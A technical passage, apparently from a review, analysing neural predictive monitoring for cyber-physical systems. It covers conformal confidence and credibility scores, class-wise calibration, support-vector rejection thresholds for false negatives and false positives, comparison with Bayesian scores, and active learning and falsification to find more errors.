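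Confidence is high here because errors are rare in the calibration set as a whole. The credibility of only 0.011 is a better warning. With accurate networks, even a slightly reduced confidence can be a bad sign, because almost all confidence values in the preliminary experiments lay in a very narrow band just below 100%.

The level $\varepsilon$ is also not the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose a monitor accepts a prediction only when the region contains a single label. A region with both labels is never wrong and an empty region always is, so the remaining errors all fall on the accepted predictions. Their error rate is

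$$\sigma=\frac{\varepsilon-P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

With $\varepsilon=5\%$, 1% of regions empty and 60% containing a single label, the error rate among accepted predictions is 6.7%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove this formula for a setting in which the true label arrives after every prediction and joins the data. The preliminary monitor paper applied it to a fixed calibration set, where it is only approximate, because an unlucky calibration set can make the true error rate higher. To allow for this, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues lower $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2h}$, where $h$ is the size of the calibration set and $\delta$ is the risk of failure the designer will tolerate. For 6,000 examples and a 5% risk, the reduction is 1.6 percentage points, about ninety times the levels used in the preliminary paper, so this correction cannot certify error rates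 as low as those.

A running plant breaks the exchangeability condition because each state closely resembles the one before it. Cairoli and colleagues warn that the method must then be adapted for the guarantee to hold. The practical effect may be small, however. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) reports tests of monitors that receive only noisy and incomplete measurements, in which regions for sequential data still contained the true answer about as often as intended. These tests used simulated systems, and a plant with different dynamics could behave differently.

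Deliberately adding difficult cases to the calibration set also breaks the condition. The 2019 paper argues that the guarantee still holds if the training and calibration sets receive the same kind of additions. Cairoli and colleagues later accepted that it does not, because the additions don't change the states the monitor will encounter. In their tests, the regions still became more reliable after such additions, because the retrained network was better at the difficult cases. With a target of 95%, the regions contained the true answer between 96.6% and 99.99% of the time on five systems.

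### Calibrating within each class

An average guarantee, like a low overall error rate, can hide poor performance on a rare class, which in a safety monitor is often the dangerous one. If 5% of states are positive, a method with $\varepsilon=5\%$ could leave the true label out of the region for every positive state and still meet its guarantee. Cairoli and colleagues note that in unbalanced data the rare class tends to have the higher error rate.

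The remedy is to compare a case only with calibration examples that truly have the label under test:

$$p_y=\frac{\#\{i:y_i=y,\ \alpha_i\ge\alpha(x,y)\}+1}{\#\{i:y_i=y\}+1}.$$

The guarantee then holds separately for positive and negative cases. In the earlier example, the network labelled a state negative with a confidence of 0.995. If only 49 of the 999 calibration examples are positive, and the four large scores all belong to them, the p-value of the positive label rises from 0.005 to $5/50=0.1$, and confidence drops to 0.90. The network had been at least this sure that four of the 49 dangerous states were safe, and pooling them with 950 negative examples made such errors look rare.

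Class-wise confidence is also directly related to the ROC curve. For a negative prediction, the p-value of the positive label is roughly the share of dangerous states that the classifier would miss if it predicted negative for every output up to this one. This share is the false negative rate, $\mathrm{FNR}(t_1)$, in the formula for the lower cost threshold. For a positive prediction, the p-value of the negative label similarly approximates the false positive rate.

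Class-wise scores are particularly important for a pair of rejection rules. Pooled scores are identical for a positive and a negative prediction with the same $L$, so a rule that receives only these scores, as in 2019, cannot treat the two predictions differently. Class-wise calibration usually gives them different scores because it compares them with different examples.

Class-wise calibration needs a larger calibration set. With 49 positive examples, the smallest possible p-value for the positive label is $1/50$, so a negative prediction can never have a confidence above 0.98. Reaching 0.999 takes 999 positive examples. Bortolussi and colleagues pooled the classes when they computed confidence and credibility for their monitors. In the journal version, they used class-wise calibration only in an extra experiment on the rejection rule itself, where the network's errors were the rare class.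 For systems with a small unsafe region, they sampled positive and negative states in balanced numbers. This supplies more positive examples, but the calibration data no longer reflect how often the plant is in a positive state.

### Why credibility is unstable for an accurate classifier

When a network is very accurate, nearly all the calibration scores are close to zero. The predicted label's score usually is too, so a tiny change in the network's output can move it past thousands of calibration scores. Suppose retraining lowers the likelihood the network assigns to a correct prediction from 0.9999 to 0.9995, which raises the predicted label's score from 0.0001 to 0.0005. If half of the calibration scores lie between those two values, credibility falls by 0.5, although nothing important about the prediction has changed.

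Confidence hardly changes because it depends on the other label's score, which falls from 0.9999 to 0.9995, and an accurate network has few calibration scores in that range. A less accurate network has more large scores and fewer tiny ones, so confidence becomes more sensitive and credibility less sensitive.

Bortolussi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a two-variable model of a spiking neuron, which is easy to map. They trained the network twice on the same data and mapped credibility each time. Credibility was low around the network's errors in both maps, but elsewhere it varied widely. A rule trained on such scores rejects many correct predictions. To make the scores more stable, they looked for states that the current rule rejected, labelled them with the exact checker and added them to the calibration set. Uncertain states have scores well above zero, so they fill a range that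 previously had few scores. In the new maps, the areas of low credibility fitted more closely around the errors.

### Conformal and Bayesian scores compared in 2021

Conformal scores add no new ranking information, so a designer might prefer a measure that does, such as the spread of a Bayesian neural network's outputs. A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability distribution to its weights instead of fixing each weight at a single value. Drawing many sets of weights gives many outputs for the same state, and their spread indicates how uncertain the network is. Two networks with the same average output can differ in spread, so the spread could reveal errors that can't be detected from a single output.

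No one can compute the distribution of the weights exactly for a useful network. Variational inference approximates it by fitting a simpler distribution, commonly a Gaussian. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples a long sequence of possible weights, which would reproduce the exact distribution if it ran forever. In the journal version of their paper, Bortolussi and colleagues drew 100 outputs per state with each method and used their mean and variance as scores.

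They tested all three approaches on six simulated systems: the water tanks, the helicopter, the spiking neuron, an inverted pendulum, an artificial pancreas and a cruise controller. Each test had 10,000 states, and the results are averages over five runs. The table shows the mean of these results over the six systems. Its last column is an estimate based on each system's error counts and detection rates.

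| Scores | Errors by the network | Detection rate | Rejection rate | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 32 | 99.53% | 4.74% | 0.3 |
| Variational inference | 105 | 86.18% | 5.19% | 14 |
| HMC | 166 | 95.27% | 9.87% | 8 |

Bortolussi and colleagues state these HMC rates in their text. Their results for the individual systems average 95.94% detection and 11.87% rejection, so HMC caught slightly more errors but rejected noticeably more predictions than they state.

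Conformal scores had a higher detection rate and a lower rejection rate than HMC on all six systems, and than variational inference on four of them. On the other two, the pendulum and the water tanks, variational inference rejected far fewer predictions but missed more errors. For the water tanks, it rejected 1.06% of predictions and detected 74.92% of errors, while the conformal scores rejected 4.40% and detected 100%. It is unclear which scores separated errors better on these two systems because there are no results at equal rejection rates.

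Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the Bayesian methods' weaker results to a series of approximations. The distribution of the weights is approximate, the mean and variance discard some of the information in the outputs, and the classifier that learned the rejection rule from them was also approximate. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate these causes. Each approach had its own network, and the conformal rule used a different kind of classifier from the Bayesian ones. The Bayesian networks also made three to five times as many errors to begin with. A fairer test would apply all the scores to one network and include the plain likelihood $L$ as a baseline.

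The practical case for the conformal scores is stronger. On the water tanks, variational inference took 14 milliseconds per state and HMC took 8.1, compared with about 2 for the conformal monitor. The Bayesian networks also needed careful tuning. In one run with HMC on the tanks, adding randomly chosen data without retuning cut the detection rate from 96.8% to 52.58%, and retuning raised it to 96.45%. Cairoli and colleagues also point out that Bayesian scores have no guarantee of their own, because they depend on the designer's initial assumptions about the weights. A designer can still get the conformal guarantee by applying conformal prediction to the average output of a Bayesian network.

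Bortolussi and colleagues expected Bayesian methods to do better with noisy or incomplete measurements. Their follow-up on such measurements (Cairoli and colleagues) tested only conformal scores, so it could not show whether Bayesian methods do better. Rejection rules based on conformal scores still caught nearly all the errors on most systems. For a monitor that received noisy water levels, the rule caught 85 of 89 errors and rejected 7.45% of the cases. For one that received only a noisy reading of the helicopter's altitude, the rule caught all 34 errors and rejected 8.47%.

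These 2021 results are for small networks on simulated systems, and the low rejection rates depended on very accurate classifiers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a simple nearest-neighbour classifier that started with only 100 training examples from a dataset on the biodegradability of chemicals. Whatever level they chose, at most about 40% of the cases had a single-label region, so the monitor would have had to reject at least about 60%.

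## Training one rule for each type of error

Each of the network's predictions on the calibration set has a confidence score and a credibility score, and is known to be right or wrong. In 2019 Bortolussi and colleagues used these predictions to learn, for each type of error, how low the scores can fall before the monitor should reject a prediction.

### Building the two datasets

The first step is to give each calibration point the scores it would have had as a new case. The p-value formula adds 1 for the case under test, but a calibration point's own nonconformity score is already in the list used to compute the p-values. To avoid counting the point twice, Bortolussi and colleagues remove its score and compute its p-values from the remaining $q-1$ scores.

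They then build two datasets with identical inputs, the confidence and credibility of every calibration point. Only the labels differ.

| Network's answer | Truth | Label in the FN dataset | Label in the FP dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 1 | 0 |
| positive | negative | 0 | 1 |
| positive | positive | 0 | 0 |

Very few points have the label 1. On the spiking neuron, the network made 17.2 false negatives and 24.6 false positives per 10,000 test states. At these rates, 6,000 calibration points contain about 10 false negatives and 15 false positives. The examples below use these counts.

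Confidence is a coarse measure in such a dataset. The label that the network did not choose always has a nonconformity score above 0.5, and only errors have true-label scores that high, so the p-value used to calculate confidence depends only on a count of errors. With 25 errors among 6,000 points, and ignoring random tie-breaking, confidence can take only 26 values, from 99.57% to 99.98%. The error to which the network gave the highest probability has the same confidence as every correct prediction with a higher probability, and these are usually the great majority. Any confidence threshold that rejects that error therefore rejects all of them too. Credibility can separate them because it also depends on the scores of correct predictions.

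### Learning the four thresholds

Bortolussi and colleagues find the limits with support vector classifiers (SVCs). An SVC separates two groups of points with a boundary that stays as far as possible from both. Lin, Lee and Wahba (2002) describe the standard version in *Support Vector Machines for Classification in Nonstandard Situations*. Each point has an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for one group (here, the errors of the chosen type) and $-1$ for the other. A linear SVC computes $f(x)=wx+b$ and assigns a point to the first group if $f(x)$ is positive.

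If the groups do not overlap, the SVC takes the smallest $w$ for which $f$ is at least 1 on every point of the first group and at most $-1$ on every point of the second. The gap between those two levels is $2/|w|$ wide, so the smallest $w$ gives the widest gap, known as the margin. If the groups overlap, no $w$ satisfies every condition. Each point then has a slack, the amount by which it falls short:

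$$\xi_i=\max\big(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)\big).$$

The SVC minimises the average slack plus $\lambda w^2$, where the user chooses $\lambda$ to balance a small slack against a wide margin.

With a single input, the boundary is a number, $-b/w$. Bortolussi and colleagues train one SVC on confidence and another on credibility in each dataset, which gives four thresholds. The FN thresholds, learned from false negatives, reject a prediction if its confidence or credibility is too low. The FP thresholds, learned from false positives, work the same way. They considered learning a weighted sum of the two measures but preferred separate thresholds because they are easier to interpret. The published monitor combines all four thresholds into one decision, though a designer can also use the FN pair alone.

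The scale of the inputs matters because the SVC penalises a large $w$. The magnitude of $w$ would have to be about 480 for $f$ to pass from 1 to $-1$ within the narrow band of confidence values. A designer should therefore stretch the confidence scale before training or choose a very small $\lambda$.

### The 2021 version with a curved boundary

In the journal version, Bortolussi and colleagues replaced the separate thresholds with one SVC that takes both measures together. The designer chooses an error type, labels the calibration points accordingly and trains a single classifier. It uses a radial kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

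$$k(u,u')=\exp\!\big(-g\,\lVert u-u'\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are pairs of confidence and credibility. The similarity is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on $g$. For a new case, the SVC takes a weighted sum of the case's similarities to calibration points, with positive weights for errors and negative weights for the rest, then adds a constant. It rejects the prediction if the total is above zero. The boundary can therefore curve around groups of errors. In the group's experiments, the radial kernel outperformed linear and polynomial ones.

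The extra flexibility of a radial kernel risks overfitting. Confidence and credibility both rise with the likelihood $L$ of the predicted label, so apart from tie-breaking all the points lie along a single curve. A threshold cuts this curve once, but a radial kernel can cut it several times, so the monitor might reject one prediction and accept another with a lower $L$. With only ten false negatives to learn from, such a reversal could easily be due to chance. In their work on noisy measurements, Cairoli and colleagues went back to a linear classifier and found that it performed well enough, especially on very unbalanced data.

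### How the penalties work

An ordinary SVC, which gives every point the same weight, would be of little use here. If 10 of 6,000 points are false negatives, a classifier that never rejects is right 99.8% of the time. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore multiply each point's slack by a penalty that depends on its label. For error type $e$, with $n_e$ errors among $q$ points, the penalties are

$$P_e=\begin{pmatrix}0 & \dfrac{q}{2r_e(q-n_e)}\\[2ex] \dfrac{r_e\,q}{2n_e} & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

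The lower left entry is the penalty for overlooking an error, and the upper right entry is the penalty for a needless rejection. The designer chooses a separate $r_e$ for each error type, $r_{FN}$ for false negatives and $r_{FP}$ for false positives. Unlike the $r$ in the cost rule, these settings do not represent costs.

The ratio of the penalty for an overlooked error to the penalty for a needless rejection is $r_e^2(q-n_e)/n_e$. Raising $r_e$ increases the first penalty and decreases the second, so doubling $r_e$ quadruples the ratio. The table gives the figures for 10 false negatives among 6,000 points.

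| $r_{FN}$ | Penalty for missing an error | Penalty for a needless rejection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 1.00 | 150 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.50 | 599 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.25 | 2,396 |

At $r_{FN}=1$, the 10 false negatives have the same total weight as the other 5,990 points. Missing one false negative is therefore as bad as needlessly rejecting 599 of the other points, which is 10% of each group.

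Even a setting of 1 implies a particular cost for a missed danger. In the worked example, a missed danger cost 100 and a rejection cost 1. Accepting a false negative instead of rejecting it costs an extra 99, so the right ratio is 99 and the matching setting is about 0.41. A setting of 1 makes the penalties six times as strict as those costs justify. The implied cost also changes with the network's accuracy. If a better network made 5 false negatives instead of 10, the ratio at $r_{FN}=1$ would double to 1,199, even though a missed danger would be no more harmful.

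A designer who knows the costs can calculate the setting. Let $k$ be the extra cost of overlooking an error divided by the cost of a needless rejection, and let $\phi$ be the share of predictions that will contain this error when the monitor is in use. Then

$$r_e^2=k\,\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

This follows from the weights that Lin and colleagues derive for training samples whose class proportions differ from the target population's. If someone has added errors to the calibration set, $\phi$ should still be the share expected in use. The formula assumes that the errors in the set are typical of those that will occur in use, which is not true if the designer deliberately collected the most uncertain cases.

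Bortolussi and colleagues suggest setting $r_{FN}$ above 1 when false negatives have severe consequences, and $r_{FP}$ below 1 to reduce the number of rejections. They also advise improving the network first and only then deciding whether to let some false positives through. In all their 2019 experiments, however, they left both settings at 1, so they did not test giving priority to false negatives.

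With both settings at 1, the penalties for the two types of error differ only according to how rare each type is. In four of the five systems tested in 2019, false negatives were rarer than false positives and so had the larger penalty. On the fifth, the water tanks, false positives were rarer, so a false alarm had a slightly larger penalty than a missed danger. If the calibration set had the same proportions of errors as the test set, missing a false positive on the water tanks counted as about 1,160 needless rejections and missing a false negative as about 1,040.

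Trying other settings would not have taken long. Training the network, building the datasets and fitting the four SVCs took about 10 seconds for a system with 20,000 labelled states and about 80 seconds for the helicopter, with 100,000. A designer can train rules with several values of $r_{FN}$ and use separate test data to compare how many errors each rule catches and how many predictions it rejects.

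### Are the learned thresholds optimal?

Bortolussi and colleagues state as a formal proposition that their thresholds are the best approximate solutions to the problem of minimising the probability that the rule wrongly predicts whether an error of the chosen type has occurred. This does not hold for a weighted SVC. The problem gives equal weight to missing an error of that type and to rejecting a prediction without one, so its ideal solution rejects a prediction only if the chance of such an error is above one half.

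Lin and colleagues proved what a weighted SVC aims for instead. If $u$ is the penalty for overlooking an error and $v$ the penalty for a needless rejection, the ideal solution rejects when the chance of an error is above

$$\frac{v}{u+v}.$$

With the 2019 penalties at $r_{FN}=1$, this limit is exactly $n_{FN}/q$, or 1 in 600 in the running example, so the ideal rule rejects any prediction more likely than average to be a false negative. At $r_{FN}=2$ the limit drops to about 1 in 2,400. Rejecting at such low probabilities is a sensible aim for a safety monitor, but the limit is far below one half.

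In *Balancing the Scales*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved that minimising an error rate that weights classes unequally does not ensure the lowest unweighted error rate, even with unlimited data. In one of their image-recognition tests, the largest of ten classes had 200 times as many images as the smallest. A network trained with class weights classified 92.36% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.81% for one trained without them. Losing some accuracy can be worthwhile when the rare class matters more, as it does in a monitor.

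The claim would not hold even with equal penalties, because an SVC minimises slack rather than the number of mistakes. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that if some linear classifier gets all but a share $\nu$ of the points right by a margin of at least $M$, minimising the slack guarantees an error rate of at most $\nu(1+1/M)$. If $\nu$ is 1% and $M$ is 0.1, the guarantee is only 11%. No other method that minimises a convex loss with a linear classifier can guarantee better than half that figure, so the SVC is a good choice among these methods.

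For example, suppose all ten false negatives have a credibility of 0.03. Credibility is essentially a rank, so the other predictions are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold just above 0.03 would catch every false negative and needlessly reject about 3% of the other predictions. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the weighted SVC instead puts the threshold at 0.045 and needlessly rejects about 4.5%. Correct predictions with a credibility below 0.03 are on the wrong side of either threshold, and a steep $f$ increases their slack. The SVC therefore makes $f$ less steep, which moves the threshold further from the errors.

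In this example, raising $r_{FN}$ from 1 to 2 has no effect because none of the false negatives has any slack left to penalise. The setting matters when some errors have much higher credibility than the others and the SVC has to trade them off against correct predictions. A designer therefore cannot tell from the penalty ratio alone how much stricter the threshold will be.

The group left points out only when computing the scores, so their use of cross-validation does not justify the proof sketch's further claim that the thresholds are optimal for any new state. They trained the SVCs on the whole calibration set, and each FN threshold depends on about ten errors. Another random set of 6,000 states could easily contain seven or thirteen false negatives, at different levels of credibility. The good results on 10,000 separate test states are better evidence for the thresholds than the proposition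 is.

In the journal version, Bortolussi and colleagues still call their rejection criteria optimal in places, but they more accurately describe the learned separation as "(sub-)optimal". When a rule uses only one measure, a designer can find the best threshold for the calibration set without an SVC. A threshold can split 6,000 values in at most 6,001 ways, and a computer can add up the penalties for each one. The group did something similar for its Bayesian monitors, choosing the threshold with the largest difference between the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions rejected. This is the same as minimising the total penalty at $r_e=1$.

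### Training each rule on its own label

The FN dataset also includes the network's positive predictions. These cannot be false negatives, so they are all labeled 0, even the false positives. The FN rule therefore trains on uncertain and wrong predictions as examples of what to accept, and the FP rule likewise trains on false negatives as examples to accept.

The false positives do little harm. In the running example, each has a penalty of 0.5 in the FN dataset, so all 15 add up to 7.5, compared with 300 for a single false negative. The correct positive predictions matter more because there are so many of them. They can make negative predictions with the same credibility look safer than they are.

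Suppose the network labels 5,000 of the 6,000 calibration points negative and 1,000 positive. One range of credibility contains 400 positive predictions and 400 negative predictions, including one false negative. In the full FN dataset, the chance of a false negative in this range is 1 in 800, below the limit of 1 in 600, so the ideal FN rule accepts all 800 predictions. Among the negative predictions alone, the chance is 1 in 400, above the limit of 1 in 500, so the ideal rule rejects all 400.

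The remedy is to train the FN rule only on negative predictions and the FP rule only on positive ones, and to apply each rule only to the kind of prediction it was trained on. The FN rule's training data keeps all its false negatives, because every false negative is a negative prediction. The remedy follows from the definitions of the two errors, but none of the neural predictive monitoring papers from 2019 and 2021 tests it. The 2019 results are for the joined rule only, so they do not show how much the mixed datasets affected each rule separately.

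Earlier work has set rejection thresholds by class. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for the classes. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) describes an SVC with separate rejection thresholds for the positive and negative classes. The designer chooses both to minimise $E+w_rR$, where $E$ is the error rate among accepted training examples, $R$ is the share rejected and $w_r$ is the weight given to rejections. This sum treats both kinds of error alike, so a designer who wanted to prioritise avoiding missed dangers would have to weight the two separately.

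Splitting the data also changes what the penalty settings mean, because each dataset has fewer points but the number of errors stays the same. With all 6,000 points and 15 false positives, missing a false positive at $r_{FP}=1$ counts as much as 399 needless rejections. With only the 1,000 positive predictions, it counts as much as about 66. Keeping the original ratio would require raising $r_{FP}$ to about 2.5. The FN rule needs only a small adjustment, to about 1.1, since most of the predictions in this example are negative. The formula for choosing $r_e$ from the costs still works if $\phi$ is redefined as the share of errors among predictions with the relevant label.

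## Finding enough errors to learn from

Splitting the errors by type leaves each rule with very few examples. The spiking neuron's 6,000 calibration states include only about 10 false negatives. At the rates Bortolussi and colleagues measured in 2019, 6,000 states would contain about 6 false negatives for the water tanks and 4 for the cruise controller.

### How much a threshold depends on ten examples

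A simplified rule shows how much the result depends on which false negatives happen to be in the calibration set. It sets the credibility threshold at the highest credibility of any known false negative, so it rejects all $n$ of them. The next false negative is equally likely to take any place in the credibility ranking of all $n+1$, so the chance that it ranks highest and the rule accepts it is $1/(n+1)$. With ten examples, the rule accepts one future false negative in eleven on average.

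The rule can do much worse with an unlucky calibration set. The probability that it accepts more than a share $x$ of future false negatives is $(1-x)^n$. With ten examples, it has a 5% chance of accepting more than 26% of future false negatives.

The table shows this for an invented case in which the credibility of false negatives follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02. Because credibility is essentially a rank, a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of all predictions. Each range covers the middle 90% of possible calibration sets.

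| False negatives in the set | Predictions rejected | Future false negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% to 10.6% | 26% to 0.5% |
| 30 | 4.7% to 12.7% | 9.5% to 0.2% |
| 100 | 7.0% to 15.2% | 3.0% to 0.05% |

With ten examples, two designers who use the same network and the same method could get rejection rates that differ by a factor of four. A support vector classifier tends to put the threshold somewhat beyond the errors, which reduces the misses, but the threshold still depends on those ten examples.

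### A better classifier leaves fewer errors

In their journal version, Bortolussi and colleagues point out that a more accurate network makes the rejection rule harder to train because it supplies fewer errors, so a poor network may lead to a better rule. They propose to balance these effects by tuning how the rule is trained. A higher penalty makes each error count for more but does not supply more errors, so the threshold still depends on the same few examples.

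Their 2019 experiment shows the effect. For comparison with a more selective method, they added about 5,750 randomly chosen states to the spiking neuron's data and put about 30% of them in the calibration set. After retraining, the network's false negatives fell from 17.2 to 10.8 per 10,000 states. At those rates, the calibration set would contain about eight false negatives instead of about ten, even though it had grown by 29%.

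Image classifiers have the same problem. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) describes ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict when a classifier is wrong. Deep networks make few errors on their own training data, so the researchers also tried training ConfidNet on held-out data. This lowered the error-detection score in five of six tests, by up to 24 percentage points. The exception was a classifier with only about 66% accuracy, which made many errors on the held-out data too. Holding out more data would supply more errors but leave less for training the classifier.

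### Checking the most uncertain states

Random sampling is a slow way to find more false negatives. On the water tanks, about one random state in 1,040 is a false negative. At 2.4 seconds per state, the exact checker needs about 42 minutes to find one and nearly three days to find 100. The 2019 rule rejected 597 of 10,000 states, and these included all the false negatives. Checking only rejected states would therefore find one false negative in every 62 states, or one every two and a half minutes.

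This is the idea behind active learning, in which the current model determines which examples are worth labelling. Bortolussi and colleagues do it in two phases. On the spiking neuron, the steps were as follows:

1. Draw 100,000 random states and apply the current rejection rule. At its test rejection rate of 5.68%, it rejects about 5,700.
2. Label the rejected states exactly, add them temporarily to the calibration set and retrain the rejection rule, but not the network.
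3. Draw another 200,000 random states and apply the refined rule, which rejected about 5,750.
4. Label these as well, then add about 70% of them to the training set and 30% to the calibration set.
5. Retrain the network, recompute every confidence and credibility score, and train a new rejection rule. The old thresholds no longer apply, because the scores depend on the network.

The first phase is meant to stabilise the credibility scores, and the refined rule rejected only 2.9% of the second pool. However, the two phases together needed about 11,400 labels, as many as the original rule would have needed on the second pool alone. The first phase therefore does not reduce labelling, but it makes the final datasets smaller and more relevant. A smaller calibration set also makes the monitor faster at runtime.

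One round took about 10 minutes for the spiking neuron and the artificial pancreas, where a simulator can supply the labels. The helicopter took about 70 minutes because its pools were larger. The water tanks and the cruise controller, which need the checker dReal, took about 2.25 hours. For the tanks, the round added roughly 10,100 labels, half as many as in the original dataset.

In the journal version, Bortolussi and colleagues halved the pools and reported a time of 21 minutes for the tanks. That time does not fit their own labelling speed, because the first batch alone would contain about 2,200 states and take almost an hour and a half to label.

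Active learning can also ease the shortage of examples for the rejection rule. On the spiking neuron, the retrained network made 5.4 false negatives per 10,000 states, so the pool of 200,000 would contain about 108. If the refined rule selected nearly all of them, the calibration set's 30% share would bring its total to about 35 false negatives, up from 10. For the water tank, the same estimate gives only about 7, up from 6, because the network improved so much.

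### The 2019 results for each type of error

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the method on five systems, with 10,000 test states each. The table adds up their results, which are averages over five runs. "Accepted" errors are those the combined rejection rule did not reject.

| | False negatives made | of which accepted | False positives made | of which accepted | Rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
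| Initial | 87.6 | 0.2 | 120.8 | 1.8 | 3.46–9.88% |
| After adding random states | 73.2 | 1.0 | 87.6 | 0.6 | 3.91–7.21% |
| After active learning | 24.4 | 1.4 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.51–2.74% |

Active learning reduced the networks' errors by about three quarters, from 208.4 to 49.4, and the mean rejection rate from 6.2% to 1.2%. Adding the same number of random states left 160.8 errors and a mean rejection rate of 5.3%. The comparison somewhat favours active learning because it leaves out the labels used in its first phase. Counting them would roughly double the labelling budget, but twice as many random states would probably not have closed the gap.

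The results for safety are less reassuring, because every error that the rule accepted after active learning was a false negative. The networks made far fewer false negatives than before, but the number that the rule accepted rose from 0.2 to 1.4 per 50,000 states. The rule detected 94.3% of false negatives, down from 99.8%, and 100% of false positives, up from 98.5%.

The overall figures don't show this change. The total number of accepted errors fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the overall detection rate after active learning was still 97.2%. Bortolussi and colleagues report that accuracy on accepted predictions rose from 99.9956% to 99.9992%, but their table gives 99.9971% for the second figure. Even the lower figure is an improvement, though it came entirely from accepting fewer false positives.

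These counts are very small. Over all five runs, the rules accepted one false negative before active learning and seven afterwards, six on the helicopter and one on the artificial pancreas. The runs for each system shared the same test states, so the six on the helicopter could come from as few as two states that several networks got wrong. The experiment does not establish that active learning makes rules worse at catching false negatives, but it shows why designers should report the two types of error separately. The 2021 results pool the two types, so they cannot settle the question.

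### What the added states do to the calibration set

The helicopter's misses are more likely due to the mix of states in its enlarged calibration set than to a shortage of examples. The refined rule rejected 4.4% of random helicopter states, but states it rejects made up about 22% of the calibration set after the additions. A shortage is unlikely to be the cause because the set of about 30,000 states contained around 100 false negatives even before active learning.

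With the penalty setting $r$ at 1, the correct predictions together carry the same weight as all the errors. Rejecting the whole uncertain group would therefore add about five times the penalty for needless rejections that it would in a random sample. This pushes the classifier towards accepting more uncertain predictions, so it rejects less often and accepts more errors. Part of the fall in rejection rates may thus come from a more lenient rule rather than a better network, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

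Weighting the examples would correct the mix. The designer knows from the pool that the uncertain group makes up 4.4% of random states, so each of its members in the helicopter's calibration set should count as about one sixth of a state. The rule could still learn from the extra false negatives, but each group would influence it in proportion to its share of random states. Bortolussi and colleagues instead gave every correct prediction the same weight.

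Adding uncertain states to the calibration set also changes what the conformal scores mean. Suppose 180 of the spiking neuron's 6,000 calibration scores are larger than a new state's score, which gives the state a credibility of 0.03. If the designer adds 1,720 uncertain states and all of them have larger scores than the new state, its credibility rises to about 0.25. A credibility threshold of 0.05 therefore no longer rejects about 5% of cases.

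This breaks the conformal guarantee, because the calibration set no longer resembles the states the monitor will encounter. The error is usually conservative, however, because larger p-values exclude the true label less often.

For cases that reach the predictor through a selection step, *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) keeps only calibration examples that passed the same selection as the new case. This stricter remedy preserves the guarantee but can leave very few examples or none. A monitor must judge every state it meets, so the matching calibration examples for its guarantee are the randomly sampled ones.

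Recent work keeps a random calibration set separate from the states chosen by active learning. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) does this when learning which states a system can reach, and *How the elastic axis folds the transonic flutter boundary* (2026) does it for flutter, a dangerous vibration of aircraft wings. The learning method samples near the boundary between stable and unstable conditions, while the calibration runs cover the whole range evenly. The guarantee therefore holds on average over that range, but not along the boundary, where most of the difficult cases are.

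*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) fixes two calibration sets before learning starts. It uses one to help choose which examples to label and the other only to check the results. A monitor's designer could similarly train the two rejection rules on a set enriched with errors and check them on a random set. The random set would still contain few false negatives, so it could reveal a serious fault in the FN rule but could not measure a low miss rate precisely.

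### Searching for false negatives directly

Active learning finds errors only among the states that the current rule rejects. If the network confidently labels a dangerous state safe, the rule accepts the prediction and nobody checks it. In their 2018 work on neural state classification, Phan and colleagues use a method they call falsification-guided adaptation, which searches for false negatives without a rejection rule.

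The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of candidate states, keeps the best ones and combines and alters them to produce new candidates. If $F(s)$ is the network's output for state $s$ and $b(s)$ is its true label, 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, the algorithm tries to minimise

$$o(s)=\frac{1}{8\,(F(s)-b(s))^2}.$$

The score is lowest when the network is confidently wrong. A dangerous state scores 12.5 if the network's output is 0.9, 0.35 if it is 0.4, and 0.13 if it is 0.01. The search also finds false positives, but Phan and colleagues keep only the false negatives. They retrain the network on all of these and repeat the search until it finds no more.

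Every candidate needs a true label, so the time this takes depends on how fast the exact method is. A simulator can label thousands of candidates quickly. On the water tanks, dReal would take almost seven hours to label 10,000 candidates.

On the spiking neuron, the quadcopter and the helicopter, the number of false negatives found dropped from hundreds or thousands to zero within five to ten rounds. The method was much less effective on a model of a car engine's fuel control, where the search still found about 70 false negatives per round. After 150 rounds, false negatives had fallen from 33 to 15 per 10,000 test states, but false positives had risen from 48 to 289.

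Phan and colleagues prove that the process eliminates false negatives with high probability, but only under demanding assumptions. The search must always find a false negative if one exists, and the retrained network must correctly classify every dangerous state in its training data. The result also doesn't limit false alarms, since a network that labelled every state dangerous would have no false negatives.

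An earlier version did not use the guided search. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) tested the spiking-neuron network on 10,000 new random states in each round and retrained it on the false negatives. Nine rounds produced only 31 false negatives, about one per 2,900 states. On a separate test of 10,000 states, the retraining reduced false negatives from 13 to 0 but raised false positives from 9 to 71.

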